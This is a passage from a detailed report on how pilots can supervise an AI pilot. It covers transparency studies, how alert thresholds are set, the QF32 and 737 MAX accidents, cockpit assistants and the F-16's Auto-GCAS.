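RoboLeader also waited for the human's approval, whereas an AI pilot in a dogfight flies the turn unless someone stops it. On the ten-step scale of automation that Wright and colleagues describe, the next step up from RoboLeader is a system that gives the human a fixed time to veto an action before it acts. A four-second forward look similarly gives the pilot about four seconds to stop the turn, and reading a reason uses up some of that time.

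Reviews have not settled whether explaining more helps, either. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, cite their earlier review, which found that transparency and the way control passes between human and automation were the two design features researchers recommended most often over three decades. Few experiments had varied both together. Citing a 2024 systematic review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, they also warn that transparency can improve understanding but gives operators another panel to scan, and that the extra scanning may outweigh the benefit.

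### What the Army's aviators saw

Vogl and colleagues, at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, tested both features with 24 qualified Army aviators who had an average of about 2,600 flying hours. The aviators worked at a desktop computer on four tasks at once:

- putting out warning lights within five seconds
- retuning a radio when they heard their own callsign
- using a joystick to keep a wandering circle on a target
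- keeping two fuel tanks near a set level while pumps shut off or failed

Software could take over any of these tasks. It performed them at about 80% (85% for the joystick task), slightly better than a beginner. A model estimated the pilot's workload from the tasks in progress. The software took over a task when the estimate rose above an upper limit and gave one back when it fell below a lower limit.

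In the "voluntary" version, a switch changed colour to suggest the handoff, and the pilot decided whether to make it. In the "forced" version, the software made the handoff itself and the pilot could not refuse. In the "opaque" version, pilots saw only the switches. The "transparent" version added a panel that showed the pilot's estimated workload and the limits that triggered a handoff. It also let pilots adjust some of the software's decision rules. Each pilot completed four ten-minute sessions, one for each combination.

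The panel did not show an intended manoeuvre, because no aircraft was turning and there was no path to predict. The software could project the pilot's own workload five seconds ahead. This might have warned her of a coming handoff, but it gave no indication of how well the software would do the task.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that transparency raised workload (η² = .35, p = .002). The effect is large, as η² is roughly the share of the variation in scores that goes with the difference between the displays. They also conclude that pilots were better at understanding the situation and predicting what came next with the opaque display. Transparency by itself did not significantly raise trust (p = .098).

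The averages in the researchers' own report support only part of this. To combine their workload measures, they reversed the performance scores so that a higher number always meant more workload. The table below undoes that reversal, so a higher performance score means better performance.

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
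| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Workload rating after the session (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Comprehension (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

According to these figures, pilots multitasked better and did better on the warning lights with the transparent display. Of the ten workload measures, only these two differed significantly between the displays. The pilots did not rate their workload differently. Comprehension was better with the opaque display, as Vogl and colleagues conclude, but projection was much better with the transparent one. In their closing discussion, they also credit transparency with supporting projection, which contradicts their summary.

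Mixed-up column labels would not fully explain this, because swapping the opaque and transparent columns would make the summary right about multitasking and projection but wrong about comprehension. Alternatively, the researchers may have lost track of which display did better when they combined the measures using principal components analysis, which compresses many related measures into a few. The plus or minus sign of each component is arbitrary, so a combined score can differ strongly between two displays without showing which was better. Until the laboratory clears this up, the study is weak evidence that transparency raises workload.

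The awareness questions also have problems. The researchers froze the simulation to ask them, which is a sound method because it does not rely on later memory. But one projection question asked how many seconds remained until the next prompt to rate workload. A pilot could get that wrong and still know exactly what the software was about to do. One comprehension question asked which tasks the software had recently taken over. Pilots who had flipped the switches themselves had an advantage on that question, which may partly explain the large effect of voluntary handoffs on awareness (η² = .58).

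The handoff method also affected trust (η² = .34), which the researchers measured partly by how much pilots watched the automated tasks. With the transparent display, 33% of pilots' looking went to the automated fuel task when the handoff was forced, and 14% when it was voluntary. Vogl and colleagues take the lower figure as a sign of better-calibrated trust. But the software performed at only about 80%, so watching it was reasonable. Less watching shows more trust, but it doesn't show whether that trust was deserved.

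Vogl and colleagues acknowledge that they had only 24 participants, compared just two extremes of transparency, allowed little time for trust to develop, and used a desktop task with no motion or danger. The panel's adjustable settings also gave pilots more to do as well as more to read. If the transparent display did increase workload, the settings could have been the cause.

### Why the results differ

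The experiments all used the word "transparency", but they gave people different information and tested them on different things.

| Experiment | What the added information was about | What people had to get right | Other work at the same time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mercado and colleagues | The agent and its recommended plans | Choosing a plan | None mentioned |
| Wright and colleagues | The agent's reasons for changing route | Accepting or rejecting the route | Finding targets, reading messages |
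| Vogl and colleagues | The pilot's estimated workload, and the limits and settings for handoffs | Four tasks, plus questions about the situation | The four tasks competed with each other |

Mercado's participants could use the information directly in the decision the researchers scored. The Army's panel could help a pilot understand why the software had taken over the fuel tanks, but it could not help her put out a warning light. For most of what the researchers measured, she could do no better than ignore the panel.

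The same problem would arise in a test of a display that shows the AI pilot's next moves. If the researchers scored only how well a battle manager assigned targets, the display could do little to raise her score except free time she would have spent checking the flying. If they scored only how many dangerous manoeuvres she caught, the display would look useful even if it made her work on the map much worse. They would need to score both and count how often she disengaged the AI pilot without good cause.

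An explanation can still help people who have a second task. In Wright's first experiment, the agent's reasons made participants less complacent even though they were also looking for targets. Chen and colleagues also describe a study by Rovira and colleagues in which people used an automated aid to schedule surveillance. Some of them could see, in green, yellow or red, how reliable the aid's information was on matters such as travel time and exposure to threats. The colours took very little reading and showed people when to doubt the aid. When the work became demanding, the performance of people who had the colours suffered less than that of people who had the aid alone.

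Few studies separate reasons from predictions, but a 2013 air traffic control experiment by Bass and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues also summarise, comes close. It compared ways of showing how uncertain an automated system's judgement was. Colours and symbols that showed the uncertainty worked better than a single probability, with or without an explanation of the logic behind it.

In the same experiment, adding the aircraft's projected path did not significantly improve people's accuracy, so designers can't assume that showing it will help. An airliner usually flies straight or turns gently, so people may be able to predict its path themselves. They could not do that for a fighter about to reverse its turn, so the projected path should help more there, but nobody in these experiments supervised an aircraft that manoeuvred so hard.

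### What pilots want from an assistant

For *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit* (2021), Zhang, Liu and Hußmann interviewed four pilots who averaged 9,230 flying hours. Three were test pilots who had flown fighters, and the fourth was a former airline pilot. The sample is too small to represent pilots in general. The interviews were about assistants for airliners, not fighters, but two of the test pilots also regularly flew passenger aircraft.

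The pilots wanted reasons mainly when the software's advice differed from what they expected. One said he needed to know why a system recommended one course over another so that he could agree with it or overrule it. The pilots monitored existing instruments in a similar way. They checked whether each number was in the green range and looked closer only if it was not.

A designer could apply this to an AI pilot by explaining only unusual manoeuvres. Software could identify them by comparing the agent's next move with what human pilots normally do in the same situation. An ordinary left turn would appear only as a line, while the outside turn on Wang's flight would also have a symbol showing its cause. The comparison would sometimes be wrong, and a manoeuvre that looks ordinary can still be a mistake. But the pilot would not have to read explanations of things she already understands.

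One of the test pilots said he "would like to be involved at least before my aircraft does anything automatically". A pilot in a dogfight cannot approve every turn, because the agent may change its plan several times a second. She could approve larger decisions, such as an attack or a retreat, and leave the turns to the software. The Army's results on voluntary handoffs partly support asking for consent, though its pilots were approving the transfer of a task rather than a tactic.

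Zhang and colleagues found that the pilots worried more about software that could not handle a complicated situation than about explanations. One pilot had tried an experimental software assistant and said he would throw it off the flight deck if it were a human co-pilot, because it did not think ahead. Another expected alerts prepared for one mission to become a nuisance when the mission changed. Explaining a bad manoeuvre may help a pilot recognise that it is bad, but does not correct it.

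### Reasons on request, on the ground or in quiet moments

Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays by default, with more detail available on demand, in training, or during quieter phases of flight. They did not test any of these arrangements, and the contradictions in their results weaken the case for hiding information. Their recommendations still make sense for explanations that take time to read.

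With detail on demand, the pilot presses a button when she wants to know why. She reads only the explanations she needs, and she can choose a moment when the radio is quiet. But getting an answer this way is slow. If she takes one second to notice a strange turn and press the button, and just over two seconds to read the nine-word reason in the earlier example, a fighter turning at 12 degrees a second will have turned about 39 degrees. That is too late to help her decide whether to stop the turn, though the reason might help her decide whether to let the agent fly the next one. The display would therefore need to keep the reason available after the manoeuvre begins.

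A pilot asks for an explanation only when something puzzles her. The trainee on Asiana flight 214, who trusted the autothrottle to maintain his speed, would probably not have asked until the speed was dangerously low. A display that always shows what the AI will do next does not depend on the pilot asking.

Explanations before a flight avoid the time pressure. A pilot in Zhang's interviews said he could talk to a young co-pilot to set expectations, and wondered how he would do that with AI. One way is to watch it fly, as the Have Remy crews did in a simulator before taking their agents into the air. An instructor could pause the simulation at an outside turn and explain what the missile was doing. If the pilot recognised the manoeuvre later, a line on her visor might be enough, because she would remember the reason for it.

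That knowledge goes out of date when engineers retrain the agent. It also covers only situations the pilot has seen, and she will most need an explanation in a new one. After the flight, she and the engineers can use the recording to compare what the agent forecast with what it did. That could teach her how far ahead its forecasts stay accurate in a close fight, which is hard to judge from a single turn. None of the experiments above tested whether explanations on the ground improve a pilot's decisions in the air.

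Any reason given to the pilot has to be the real one. RoboLeader could give clear reasons because it worked with a simple choice of routes and a set of prepared messages. With a neural network, a second program would have to infer the reason, and it could report that the agent was avoiding a missile when the agent was following the opponent. The pilot can spot a wrong forecast within seconds, when the aircraft goes somewhere else, but she may never find out that a reason was wrong. She could then rely on a false idea of how the agent makes decisions on her next flight.

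The last option is to vary the detail with the phase of flight. On the way to a fight, a display could give the agent's goal and the reasons for its approach. During hard turns, it could drop the text and keep the line. Vogl's advice to show less in busy phases makes sense for the agent's reasons, but not for its next action, which is most useful when the aircraft is manoeuvring hardest.

Some designers would go further and let software adjust the display to each pilot. In *A Multi-Domain Robotic Teammate Framework*, Scielzo and Kocak (2021) propose setting how much information a person gets based on past interactions and on trust, measured in real time with body sensors. They work for two defence companies, CAE and L3Harris, and the paper does not test whether the framework improves trust. The system would have to distinguish trust from fear, effort and the strain of high g, and even a perfect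 measurement would not show whether the agent deserved that trust.

A display that changes by itself also creates a new kind of mode confusion. If the reason for a turn is missing, the pilot might wonder whether the agent had no reason, whether the system hid it because her workload was too high, or whether the system has failed. Learning a fixed rule before take-off could reduce this confusion, for instance that written reasons disappear above 3 g and come back when the turn ends.

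## When should the display interrupt?

If the AI pilot is about to dive into a hillside while the human pilot is studying her map, something has to draw her attention to the display of what the AI will do next.

In *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams*, Sarter separates alarms from other signals by who decides to shift the pilot's attention. Designers make that decision in advance for an alarm, and they make it hard to ignore because the events that trigger it almost always deserve immediate attention. For other signals, such as a change of autopilot mode, the pilot has to decide whether to interrupt her task, and deciding also takes some attention. Sarter repeats three conditions from David Woods for keeping that demand on attention low: the pilot can pick up the signal while she carries on working, it gives her some idea of what it is about,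 and she can assess it without looking straight at it, which she can't do with a curved line on a map.

Sarter also describes a 1999 study by McFarlane that compared several ways of timing an interruption. People who could choose when to deal with the interruption worked most accurately on continuous tasks, but they risked leaving it too late. People who had to switch at once handled it promptly but made more mistakes in the work they had left. A battle manager with a four-second preview has almost no time to choose when to respond, so an alert about the next manoeuvre has to interrupt her at once. Such alerts should be rare, because they will probably cause her to make more mistakes with her targets.

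### Warning, caution, advisory

US rules for airliners sort alerts by how soon the crew must notice and respond. The original 1977 rule prescribed coloured lights. The current version, in force since January 2011, defines three tiers (FAA, *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131*, 2022). The last column below is a suggestion for an AI pilot and is not in the rule.

| Tier | Awareness | Response | Colour | Possible use with an AI pilot |
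| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | Immediate | Immediate | Red | The intended path meets the ground |
| Caution | Immediate | Later | Amber or yellow | The agent is behaving differently than it did in simulation |
| Advisory | Needed | Perhaps later | Any except red or green | The next turn points the radar away from a target |

Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, for instance with a light and a sound. The crew must be able to acknowledge and silence them, with some exceptions, and every alert must disappear when its cause does. Designers must also minimise false alerts, where the system detects something that isn't there, and nuisance alerts, which the pilot judges unnecessary. Fighters do not have to meet this rule, though military cockpits use similar tiers.

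An alert that the AI pilot is about to do something unusual does not fit neatly into any tier. Under the rule, an alert has to help the crew identify an abnormal condition and decide what, if anything, to do about it. Wang's outside turn looked strange to people, but nothing was wrong with the aircraft, and calling the turn "unusual" would not have helped the crew decide whether to take over. A maneuver that is merely strange should trigger an advisory at most. The tier should depend on the likely consequence, so a turn that looks ordinary but would fly the aircraft into the ground calls for a warning.

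The caution tier is hard to use for manoeuvres because it is meant for conditions that a pilot can respond to some time after noticing them. In an airliner, that gap can last for minutes. With a four-second preview, a caution about the next turn would become a warning almost as soon as it appeared. Cautions suit conditions that outlast a single turn, such as a failing sensor.

An upcoming hard turn fits the definition of a warning, because the pilot has to notice it and brace at once, but the turn may be safe. If every 5 g turn set off a red light and a horn, she would get dozens of warnings in one fight. A routine cue that feels and sounds nothing like a warning would be better.

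The rule also limits the use of red, amber and yellow for anything but alerts, so a designer should not draw the normal forecast line in those colours. The line could then turn red when the path becomes dangerous. Airliner collision-avoidance systems, which tell crews to climb or descend to miss another aircraft, offer a precedent. Guidance from the Department of Transportation (2013) allows such time-critical warnings to appear as graphics instead of text. The pilot would see the danger and the path leading to it in one place, though she would still need a sound or touch cue to make her look.

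### Setting the threshold

A monitor that checks the AI pilot's intended path has to turn a measurement into a decision about whether to sound an alert. Suppose it gives every minute of flight a danger score and sounds the alert when the score is above a threshold the designer picks. Dangerous minutes tend to score higher than safe ones, but some scores overlap, because a steep dive may be a mistake or a deliberate escape. A lower threshold catches more dangerous minutes but also produces more false alerts. Signal detection theory, which researchers developed in the 1950s partly for radar, describes this trade-off.

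Even a very good monitor can produce mostly false alerts if danger is rare. Let *p* be the share of minutes that are dangerous, *H* the share of dangerous minutes in which the alert sounds, and *F* the share of safe minutes in which it sounds. The chance that an alert is real is

*pH* / (*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

Suppose one minute in 1,000 is dangerous, and the alert catches 99% of dangerous minutes but also sounds in 1% of safe ones. In 100,000 minutes of flight, 100 are dangerous and 99,900 are safe. The alert sounds in 99 of the dangerous minutes and 999 of the safe ones. Only 99 of the 1,098 alerts, or about 9%, are real.

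Raising the threshold improves that share, but the monitor then misses more dangerous minutes. The next table assumes that the scores of safe and dangerous minutes follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the monitor's quality stays the same throughout.

| Threshold | Dangerous minutes caught | False alerts in 100,000 minutes | Share of alerts that are real | Best choice if a miss is this many times as costly as a false alert |
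| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 99 of 100 | 999 | 9% | 999 |
| Medium | 94 of 100 | 100 | Just under 50% | 29 |
| High | 82 of 100 | 10 | 89% | 1.5 |

The last column comes from weighing the harm of a miss, *M*, against the harm of a false alert, *N*. The alert should sound whenever the chance of danger is greater than *N* / (*M* + *N*). This threshold is low if a miss means a crash and a false alert means a moment's annoyance. But a false alert may also slow the pilot's response to the next one, and including that harm in *N* raises the threshold.

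The number of false alerts also depends on how often the monitor decides whether to alert. The low threshold gives a false alert about every 100 minutes if the monitor decides once a minute. If it made a separate decision every second and wrongly alerted in 1% of safe cases, the pilot would hear 36 false alerts an hour.

Designers can avoid some of the trade-off by arming the alert only when danger is more likely. Suppose a ground alert works only at low level, where one minute in 50 is dangerous. With the same 99% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate, two-thirds of its alerts are real. It would not warn of a collision with another aircraft at 20,000 feet, which would need a separate monitor.

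### Learning to ignore an alert

People respond less often to an alarm the more often it is false. In 1995, James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton had students work on a main task while alarms sounded. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were genuine, and most students' response rates roughly matched that share. A pilot who behaved like them would ignore about nine in ten of the low-threshold alerts above, including some genuine ones.

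A person who trusts an alarm responds when it sounds and leaves the problem alone while it is quiet. False alarms can weaken both habits, not only the first. Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley found this in 2007 with students who tracked a target while monitoring a system. False alarms also hurt the students' overall performance more than dangers the alarm missed.

The effect is weaker among professionals in real work. Wickens and other colleagues studied recordings from US air traffic control centres in 2009 and found that nearly half of the alerts about aircraft coming too close were false. They found no sign that controllers responded less at centres with more false alerts. Controllers see the aircraft on a screen and can often judge a conflict before the alert sounds. A forward look could give a pilot a similar check, because a glance at the line would show her why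 the alert had sounded. This is an inference, since none of these experiments involved a pilot supervising an AI.

A false alert does more harm if the system acts on it. Automatic ground-avoidance systems in fighters pull the aircraft up themselves, so a nuisance activation can spoil an attack or a defence.

### Graded alerts

In 1988, Robert Sorkin and two colleagues proposed "likelihood alarm displays". Instead of only sounding an alarm or staying silent, these showed the operator an estimate of how likely a problem was, such as possible, probable or certain. According to Sarter, they were better than ordinary alarms at helping busy operators decide whether and when to interrupt their work.

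The figures in the threshold table suggest why. A designer could use all three thresholds to sort the 1,098 alerts into bands. The lowest band would contain 904 alerts, 5 of them real. The middle band would contain 102, with 12 real, and the top band 92, with 82 real. A pilot who hears the same tone for every alert cannot tell the bands apart. With a different signal for each band, she could respond at once to alerts in the top band and leave those in the lowest until she next looks at the display.

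"Probable" would be a poor label for the middle band, where about one alert in nine is real. Labels such as "glance" and "act" would not suggest a probability. They would also avoid conflicting with the FAA's tiers, which rank alerts by urgency rather than certainty. A 10% chance of hitting the ground in three seconds is far more urgent than the certainty that a radar will lose its target in a minute.

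This is harder when the display shows a preview, because time is limited. Waiting two seconds to see which way the opponent breaks makes the forecast more certain, but uses up half of a four-second preview. One solution is to change the line quietly when danger is possible and sound an alarm only at the last moment when the pilot can still avoid it. If she needs two seconds to respond, the alarm has to sound at least two seconds before the danger, even if the forecast could still be wrong.

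### A vibration on the wrist

Aaron Sklar and Nadine Sarter published an experiment in 1999 on whether touch could alert pilots to unexpected mode changes. Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) describes the set-up. Twenty-one flight instructors, who averaged more than 600 hours, took turns in a simulator. A third of them had only the usual visual indications, a third had only a small vibrating device on the wrist, and the rest had both.

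Pilots with only the visual indications noticed 83% of the changes. Those with the vibration, with or without the visual indications, noticed nearly all of them. They responded in about two seconds instead of five in one case, and about one second faster for most other events. In Sarter's review, the advantage was greatest when the pilots were busiest, and the vibration did not make them worse at flying the path or spotting traffic.

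The 83% is high compared with the simulated 737 flights described earlier, in which pilots never visually checked 40% of mode changes. Sklar and Sarter had given their pilots the job of detecting the changes, so the pilots were probably watching more carefully than an airline crew would. Pilots who are not expecting a change could benefit more from touch, but they could also miss more of the vibrations.

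The vibration also indicated the type of mode change, coming on the inner wrist for one type and the outer wrist for another. Pilots misread only 7 of 168 changes. An AI pilot could signal a coming left or right turn the same way, which would help a battle manager brace without looking up.

In a companion experiment, Mark Nikolic and Sarter tried cues for peripheral vision, such as a strip of light along the bottom of the monitors. These also worked better than the ordinary mode display. Pilots misidentified only one of 576 changes, but they missed a considerable number. In a 2001 follow-up, pilots missed more of the cues when objects of similar colour were moving in the background. In a turning fight, the ground and sky sweeping past behind the symbols on a visor could have the same effect.

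Pilots can miss touch alerts too. They sometimes failed to notice the vibration when the arm wearing the device was busy, for instance moving a control. In a fighter, the shaking of the airframe and the squeeze of a g-suit, the inflating trousers that help keep blood in the upper body, could also make vibrations harder to notice. Alberto Gallace, Hong Tan and Charles Spence showed in 2006 that people can also miss a change in a pattern of vibrations if a brief vibration elsewhere on the body distracts them.

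How quickly a pilot responds also depends on which sense she is already using. Sarter summarises a 1999 study by Latorella in which people acknowledged interruptions more slowly while listening to something than while looking at something. Sarter also warns that people who expect a signal through one sense are slower to detect it through another. A pilot who has felt fifty routine taps before turns might therefore respond more slowly to a rare spoken warning.

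### Fifty minutes of messages

On 4 November 2010, the crew of Qantas flight 32 had to deal with a long list of alerts at once. A turbine disc had burst in one of the four engines of their Airbus A380 as the plane climbed through 7,000 feet after leaving Singapore. *In-flight uncontained engine failure* (2013), the report by Australia's accident investigators (ATSB), found that debris had damaged about 650 wires. The damage disrupted the hydraulics, electrical power, flight controls, brakes and fuel system together.

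The A380 has a central display called ECAM (electronic centralised aircraft monitoring), which lists faults and the steps for handling each one. The first message was an engine overheat. The procedure was to reduce that engine to idle and watch it for 30 seconds. During that time a fire warning appeared for a second or two, then the overheat message returned and the count restarted. Many more messages followed. The aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, so the crew decided to circle near the airport while they worked through the list. They told air traffic control that they needed about 30 minutes, but the initial procedures took about 50.

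It was hard to get other information to the pilots. Cabin crew could see fuel escaping from the left wing, but the flight crew did not respond to their first attempt to contact the captain. Later, the airline sent a message about the faults its computers were receiving, and the pilots had time only to acknowledge it. The second officer eventually walked through the cabin to look at the wing himself.

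The crew stopped following the list's messages about moving fuel between tanks because they were not sure the fuel system was intact. They also had to work around a landing-distance program. When they first entered nine failed systems and the aircraft's maximum landing weight, the program applied an extra safety margin for each failure and gave no result. When they entered the actual weight, which was higher, it applied the margin only once and calculated that they could stop with 100 metres to spare. The nine margins combined had made a possible landing look impossible, much as several cautious alert thresholds can together produce many false alerts.

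They landed safely, about an hour and three-quarters after the engine failed. On the final approach, they received two audible low-energy alerts, which meant the aircraft needed more thrust, and the captain increased thrust both times. A stall warning followed just before touchdown. The ATSB reports that all three were genuine. The captain still responded correctly after so many messages, perhaps partly because these alerts called for a simple action.

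Five pilots were in the cockpit because a check captain was training under a supervisor. The ATSB thinks the usual crew would probably have responded similarly, though they might have stayed in the air longer. The captain had the autopilot flying for most of that time. A fighter pilot whose AI had suffered similar damage might be unable to trust it to fly while she read, and she would have nobody to read for her.

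The remedies in the ATSB's safety summary concern the engine and how Rolls-Royce made it, not the display. One of them, a software change that shuts an engine down before its turbine can burst, also gives the crew a new message.

### One faulty sensor in the 737 MAX

The crews of two Boeing 737 MAX 8s had much less time. Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft had software called MCAS, which moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down when a sensor measured a high angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A faulty reading from either of two sensors was enough to activate it.

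The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019, describes what the pilots faced on both flights. The left sensor read far too high. The captain's control column shook, the usual warning of a stall, and the crew got alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine or ten seconds. The pilots could counter it with switches on the control wheel, but it could start again five seconds later. On the Lion Air flight, it started again more than 20 times in about six minutes.

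The crew could stop MCAS by moving two other switches, which cut electrical power to the tail surface. A different Lion Air crew had done this on the same aircraft the day before and continued to their destination. The Ethiopian crew apparently did it too, but the nose was already trimmed down and they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before impact, power to the tail surface seems to have been back on, and MCAS trimmed the nose down again.

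Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement of this kind and correct it immediately. It tested that assumption in a simulator, but reproduced only the movement of the tail and not the failed sensor behind it, so the test pilots did not face a shaking column or disagreement alerts. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not properly considered how several alerts at once could affect pilots' responses.

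The shaking column was a particularly misleading false alarm because it warned of a stall while the real danger was the nose going down. A better threshold would not have helped much, since the sensor's reading was so far wrong. Comparing the two sensors would have exposed the fault.

The alerting rule already required alerts to be understandable when several occur together, and the Department of Transportation had noted that testing might need to include likely combinations of alerts. But Boeing made its assumption about pilots in a separate safety assessment, where the guidance allowed it to assume they would respond promptly and correctly. Among its seven recommendations to the FAA, the NTSB asked that manufacturers reassess such assumptions, taking into account every alert a failure could cause, and that the FAA develop sound methods for testing them. It also asked for standards for diagnostic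 tools that would show pilots which action to take first, and for the FAA then to require those tools on airliners.

The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once for each high reading. The next month, Congress barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless their alerting systems met the modern rule. In December 2022, Congress exempted the two remaining MAX models, which were not yet certified. In exchange, it required a further check on the angle sensors and a way for crews to silence a false stall warning, both on those models and on MAX aircraft already in service. These measures address the MAX's particular fault more directly than they address the NTSB's broader request for tools that rank failures.

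Testing an alert about an AI pilot's behaviour by itself in a quiet simulator could repeat Boeing's mistake. A fair test would add the radio, the missile warnings, the hard turn and any other alerts that the same fault would cause. A damaged sensor might cause errors in the agent, its forecast and the monitor at once, so the monitor should use independent data where possible.

In an AI-flown fighter, the pilot's first action is the same for many faults in the agent: to paddle off, or disengage it. The alert therefore doesn't need to explain which part of the software failed. But disengaging the agent will not repair a damaged flight control.

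### Assistants that search and assistants that act

The tool the US Air Force tested with Stanford University helps pilots find the right page and does not change the alerts. It runs on an iPad and searches technical manuals and emergency procedures for guidance that fits the problem. Stanford Report (2026) compares it to an advanced "Ctrl + F". Marc Schlichting, a doctoral student on the project, told FlightGlobal that it can return guidance within seconds, where pilots would otherwise flip through checklists and manuals.

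Twenty-four students at the Air Force Test Pilot School flew a Learjet 25 through test scenarios with and without the assistant. The team wanted to measure how the assistant affected the students' workload, decisions and ability to diagnose ambiguous failures. For problems too dangerous to try in the air, such as one failure leading to others, the team used a simulator at Stanford. The researchers were still analysing the results in January 2026 and planned to publish them, but the paper does not seem to have appeared yet.

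Such a search could have helped a crew who did not know which checklist to use, as on the 737 MAX. It would have helped the Qantas crew less, because their display was already showing procedures faster than they could carry them out. Its answer would come too late in a dogfight, as would an explanation given on request.

*Principles for 'intelligent assistant' systems in future flight deck design* (Saunders, Blundell and colleagues, 2026), published in the Royal Aeronautical Society's journal, describes a trial of an assistant that acts on its own. Four pilots each flew a simulated Airbus A330 alone, as if the other pilot were incapacitated, and an engine's oil overheated. The assistant then carried out most of the shutdown checklist. Before each action, a timer gave the pilot five to ten seconds to stop it. Depending on the scenario, a voice narrated the steps or the throttle lever moved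 by itself.

That timer is close to a forward look because it showed the next action and how soon it would happen. The pilots had trouble supervising the assistant with it. One said the checklist kept moving on while he was trying to monitor it. Another saw a timer run out, waited for the assistant to act, and then realised that the step was his. A longer delay would not necessarily help, because, as one pilot put it, "you're drawn to monitoring that to the expense of almost everything else". The pilots would rather have started the descent and spoken to air traffic control first.

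The pilots mostly disliked continuous narration, which could drown out the radio. They preferred a chime, or speech only for important events, and one wanted to be able to tell the voice to be quiet. They also wanted to confirm critical actions, such as cutting off an engine's fuel, before the assistant took them. But if a pilot intervened, the whole system switched off and left the checklist half finished. An AI pilot that stopped flying whenever the human corrected a single turn would cause the same problem and leave far less time to recover.

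Saunders and colleagues interviewed four people and did not measure how often the pilots caught a mistake. The overheating engine also left the pilots more time than the assistant's pace suggested, and several of their complaints were about being rushed for no reason. Even so, the assistant took over a second pilot's work, and the first pilot had the new job of watching the assistant.

Neither assistant filters or ranks alerts. Airliners do a little of both, such as holding back minor messages during take-off, when reading them would do more harm than waiting. A similar filter for an AI-flown fighter could hold every advisory until a hard turn ended. But deciding that a message is minor is also a detection problem, and a filter that wrongly hides one important message in a hundred has the same miss rate as the low-threshold alert above. The pilot would need a list of the held messages to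 read once the aircraft was flying level again.

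## What happened when pilots rode with a machine flying combat manoeuvres?

The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system (Auto-GCAS) already takes the controls from fighter pilots without their input. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system pulls it up and then returns control to the pilot. It entered service in September 2014, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with 12 saves involving 13 pilots. Auto-GCAS is far simpler than an AI pilot because it flies only one manoeuvre, for a few seconds, but its engineers spent thirty years working out when pilots will accept a violent manoeuvre they did not ask for.

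### A pull-up at the last moment

Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe how the system works. It locates the aircraft on a stored terrain map and compares the aircraft's projected path with the terrain. If the path would hit the ground, the software waits until almost the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

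A Pentagon safety council found in 2005–06 that the rate of these crashes had not changed, even though fighters had gained many ground-warning systems. Pilots turned off systems that warned too often, and a pilot who was unconscious or disoriented could not respond to a warning.

An automatic pull-up helps an unconscious pilot, but an early one could ruin an attack. A 1997 flight test examined how early was too early. Pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached their limit of comfort, and then rated their anxiety to show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The tests showed that pilots would accept an automatic pull-up if it started no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a hard recovery would still clear the ground. Engineers call this interval the nuisance budget.

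Earlier designers had used height above the ground as the limit, but the height a pilot needs depends on how steeply she is diving. If an aircraft dives at speed *V* and angle γ, a pull-up at *n* g and constant speed loses this much height:

*h* = (*V*²/*g*) ln[(*n* − cos γ) / (*n* − 1)]

A 5 g pull-up at 231 metres per second loses about 180 metres of height from a 30-degree dive and 640 metres from a 60-degree dive. Starting 1.5 seconds early adds about 170 and 300 metres. Over flat ground, the pull-up would therefore begin at about 350 metres for the shallower dive and 940 metres for the steeper one, ignoring the time needed to roll level. Recovery heights have also varied in service. Popular Science reports that two pilots passed out under high g over the Nevada range, and that Auto-GCAS took over at about 2,600 feet (790 metres) in one case and 4,000 feet (1,220 metres) in the other.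 Both pilots survived.

The 1.5 seconds may also help to explain why warnings failed. A pilot who needs two seconds to respond has to hear the warning at least two seconds before the last moment to pull up, but the pilots in the tests would still have considered a pull-up premature at that point. A designer would have to choose between a warning that annoys pilots and one that comes too late.

### The chevrons

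Auto-GCAS shows the pilot when it is about to take over. Two arrows on the head-up display, called chevrons, move toward each other as the aircraft approaches that point. Because the manoeuvre is always the same, the chevrons only need to show how close it is, which is much easier to read than a curved path.

For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots about what had made them trust the system. They trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms. The pilots had also seen it work reliably in tests, and they said the chevrons helped them anticipate what it would do. They liked the manoeuvre because it was the recovery they had learned to fly. A learned AI pilot may not fly such familiar manoeuvres, as Wang's outside turn showed.

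Ryan Hefron, then ACE's programme manager, recalled that the system used to pull up suddenly for no reason during testing, and that test pilots remained wary of it for years. *Air Force AI Fighter Pilots Are Strapped In* (Low, 2022) reproduces the New Yorker article by Sue Halpern in which his remarks appeared.

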